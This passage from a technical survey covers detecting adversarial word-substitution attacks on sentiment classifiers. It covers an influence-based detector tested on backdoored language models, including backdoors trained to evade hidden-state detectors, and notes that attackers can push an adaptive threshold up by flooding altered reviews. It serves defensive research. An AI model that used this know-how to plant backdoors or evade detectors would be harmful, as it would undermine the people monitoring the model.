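The extra effort isn't always large. Against RoBERTa, the partly informed version of TextFooler needed 786 queries per review instead of 625, an increase of 26%. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, the longer search barely lowered readers' ratings of how well the texts kept their meaning. A test of an informed attacker should therefore count how many altered reviews fool the classifier, escape the detector and still pass the checks for sentiment and meaning. If evasion ruins the text, that number will be small even when the detector's TPR is low.

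### Large language models used as classifiers

The transfer tests and the tests with informed attackers used BERT, RoBERTa or DeBERTa, so they do not show whether a detector could recognise word substitutions from the hidden states of a large language model asked to name a review's sentiment.

Some detectors would need changes to work on large language models. Many of these models read only from left to right, so a substitution can't affect the hidden states of earlier words. The natural counterpart to BERT's summary vector would be the hidden state at the end of the prompt, from which the model predicts its answer. Such models usually have no mask token, so GPS would have to delete words or replace them with something neutral. Their hidden states are also larger. If each has 4,096 numbers instead of BERT's 768, the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, 28 times as many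 as for BERT. RDE's reduction to 100 dimensions would help with this. However, an operator who uses the model through a commercial interface may not have access to its hidden states.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues propose a detector that doesn't use hidden states. It asks whether the model's response to a new input depends on the same parameters as its responses to trusted examples. They measure this with influence functions, which NNIF also uses, but their method needs neither the original training data nor examples of attacks:

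1. Collect a small set of examples on which the model is known to work normally.
2. Make many slightly different copies of the model by randomly varying its parameters around their trained values.
3. For each copy, record the loss on every trusted example and on the new input. For the new input, use the label that the original model predicted.
4. Compute how closely the new input's losses rise and fall with those of each trusted example, and average the results.
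5. Flag the input if the average is low.

In symbols, the score is

s(x) = (1/n) Σ corr(ℓ(zᵢ), ℓ(x)),

where z₁ to zₙ are the trusted examples, ℓ is the loss, and corr is the correlation across the copies. Suppose a trusted review has losses of 0.10, 0.14, 0.12 and 0.20 in four copies. An ordinary review with losses of 0.05, 0.07, 0.06 and 0.10 follows the same pattern, so the correlation is 1. A suspicious one with losses of 0.61, 0.57, 0.61 and 0.61 has a correlation of 0.

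Lyons Keenan and colleagues mainly tested the method on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours trained into a model and set off by a particular trigger. The method's AUC was at least 98% in every test on language models with two to eight billion parameters. In one test, the training had deliberately made the hidden states of triggered and ordinary inputs similar. The method still separated the two kinds of input perfectly, while the best hidden-state detector had an AUC of 91.0% and a Mahalanobis detector 66.0%. However, that training targeted hidden-state detectors, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work against an attacker who targets influence scores.

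The evidence on adversarial examples is preliminary and comes from images. In a plot of CIFAR-10 photographs, clean and adversarial images of the same class formed separate clusters. The method can therefore pick up a difference, but the plot doesn't give a detection rate, and the method used many test images at once rather than judging each as it arrived.

A theoretical argument also supports caution. Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor must use parameters that matter little for normal inputs, or it would damage the model's ordinary performance. A word substitution leaves the model unchanged and exploits associations the classifier learned from ordinary reviews, so the altered review may depend on much the same parameters as a genuine one. NNIF's results show that influence can help detect altered reviews, but NNIF learned from labelled attacks. On Tonni and Dras' second task,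 influential texts distinguished word-level attacks from their originals no better than nearest neighbours did.

The method needs more computation than most hidden-state detectors because it runs many copies of the model. Lyons Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest using it to confirm alarms from a detector that needs less computation. An attack that evades the first detector would never reach this method.

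### Choosing a threshold

An operator can set a detector's false positive rate using only clean reviews, but needs attack examples to set its true positive rate. A threshold that catches 90% of the reviews altered by one attack may catch far fewer of those altered by another, so it is safer to fix the false positive rate first and then measure the true positive rate on each attack.

With 2,000 clean reviews, the operator can aim for a false-positive rate of 1% by setting the threshold at the 20th-highest suspicion score. Because samples differ by chance, the true rate will probably be between 0.6% and 1.5%.

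The right rate depends on the costs of the two kinds of error. Yoo and colleagues say that the choice should depend on how critical safety is in the application. If a false alarm costs 1 unit and a missed attack costs c units, the total cost is

false alarms + c × missed attacks.

The table applies this to 10,000 reviews, of which 100 are adversarial, and a detector with made-up detection rates.

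| FPR | TPR | False alarms | Missed attacks | Cost if c = 10 | Cost if c = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 99 | 40 | 499 | 2,099 |
| 5% | 85% | 495 | 15 | 645 | 1,245 |
| 10% | 93% | 990 | 7 | 1,060 | 1,340 |

The strictest threshold does the least total harm when a missed attack is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, and the middle one does when it is 50 times as bad. The best threshold also depends on how common attacks are, which the operator can usually only estimate. If people check every flagged review, their time may limit how many reviews the detector can flag. A team that can check 50 of 5,000 reviews a day can't use a false positive rate above 1%.

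AUC is a poor guide to this choice. The two versions of the Mahalanobis detector that Colombo and colleagues tested on BERT differed by only 1.3 points in AUC, but by 17.4 points in the share of clean texts they flagged when set to catch 90% of attacks.

### What to recheck after retraining the classifier

Retraining a classifier changes its hidden states, even if its accuracy stays the same. A detector's stored means, covariances and neighbours then no longer match the network. A detector that assigns a weight to each of the 768 numbers in BERT's hidden state, like Raina and Gales's, also has to relearn those weights. GPS transfers more easily because it uses only two measurements per word. Its performance drops only slightly between RoBERTa and DeBERTa, but this is an average over several datasets and attacks, so the drop may be larger in individual cases.

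The old attack set also loses much of its value, since most of the reviews that fooled Liu and colleagues' BERT failed against a second BERT trained with a different random seed. After any retraining, the operator should:

1. Refit or retrain the detector on the new classifier's hidden states or outputs.
2. Choose the threshold again on clean reviews that played no part in fitting, and recheck the false positive rate for each kind of review, such as short or misclassified ones.
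3. Attack the new classifier afresh, including at least one attack that the detector didn't learn from and one informed attacker.
4. Compare the detector with the confidence baseline again, since retraining can make a classifier more or less confident about all reviews.

Ordinary reviews change too, as new films bring new names and vocabulary. A service that receives 5,000 reviews a day and has a false positive rate of 1% should expect about 50 false alarms a day, and the number will rarely exceed 65 by chance. If the detector flags 120 in a day, someone should read a sample to see whether the cause is an attack or a newly released film.

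Lyons Keenan and colleagues mention the option of a threshold that adjusts automatically to recent scores. This would keep the number of alarms steady as the language of reviews changes, but an attacker could push the threshold up by sending many altered reviews, and so get more of them through. Recalibrating at intervals, using only recent reviews that people have checked, avoids this problem.
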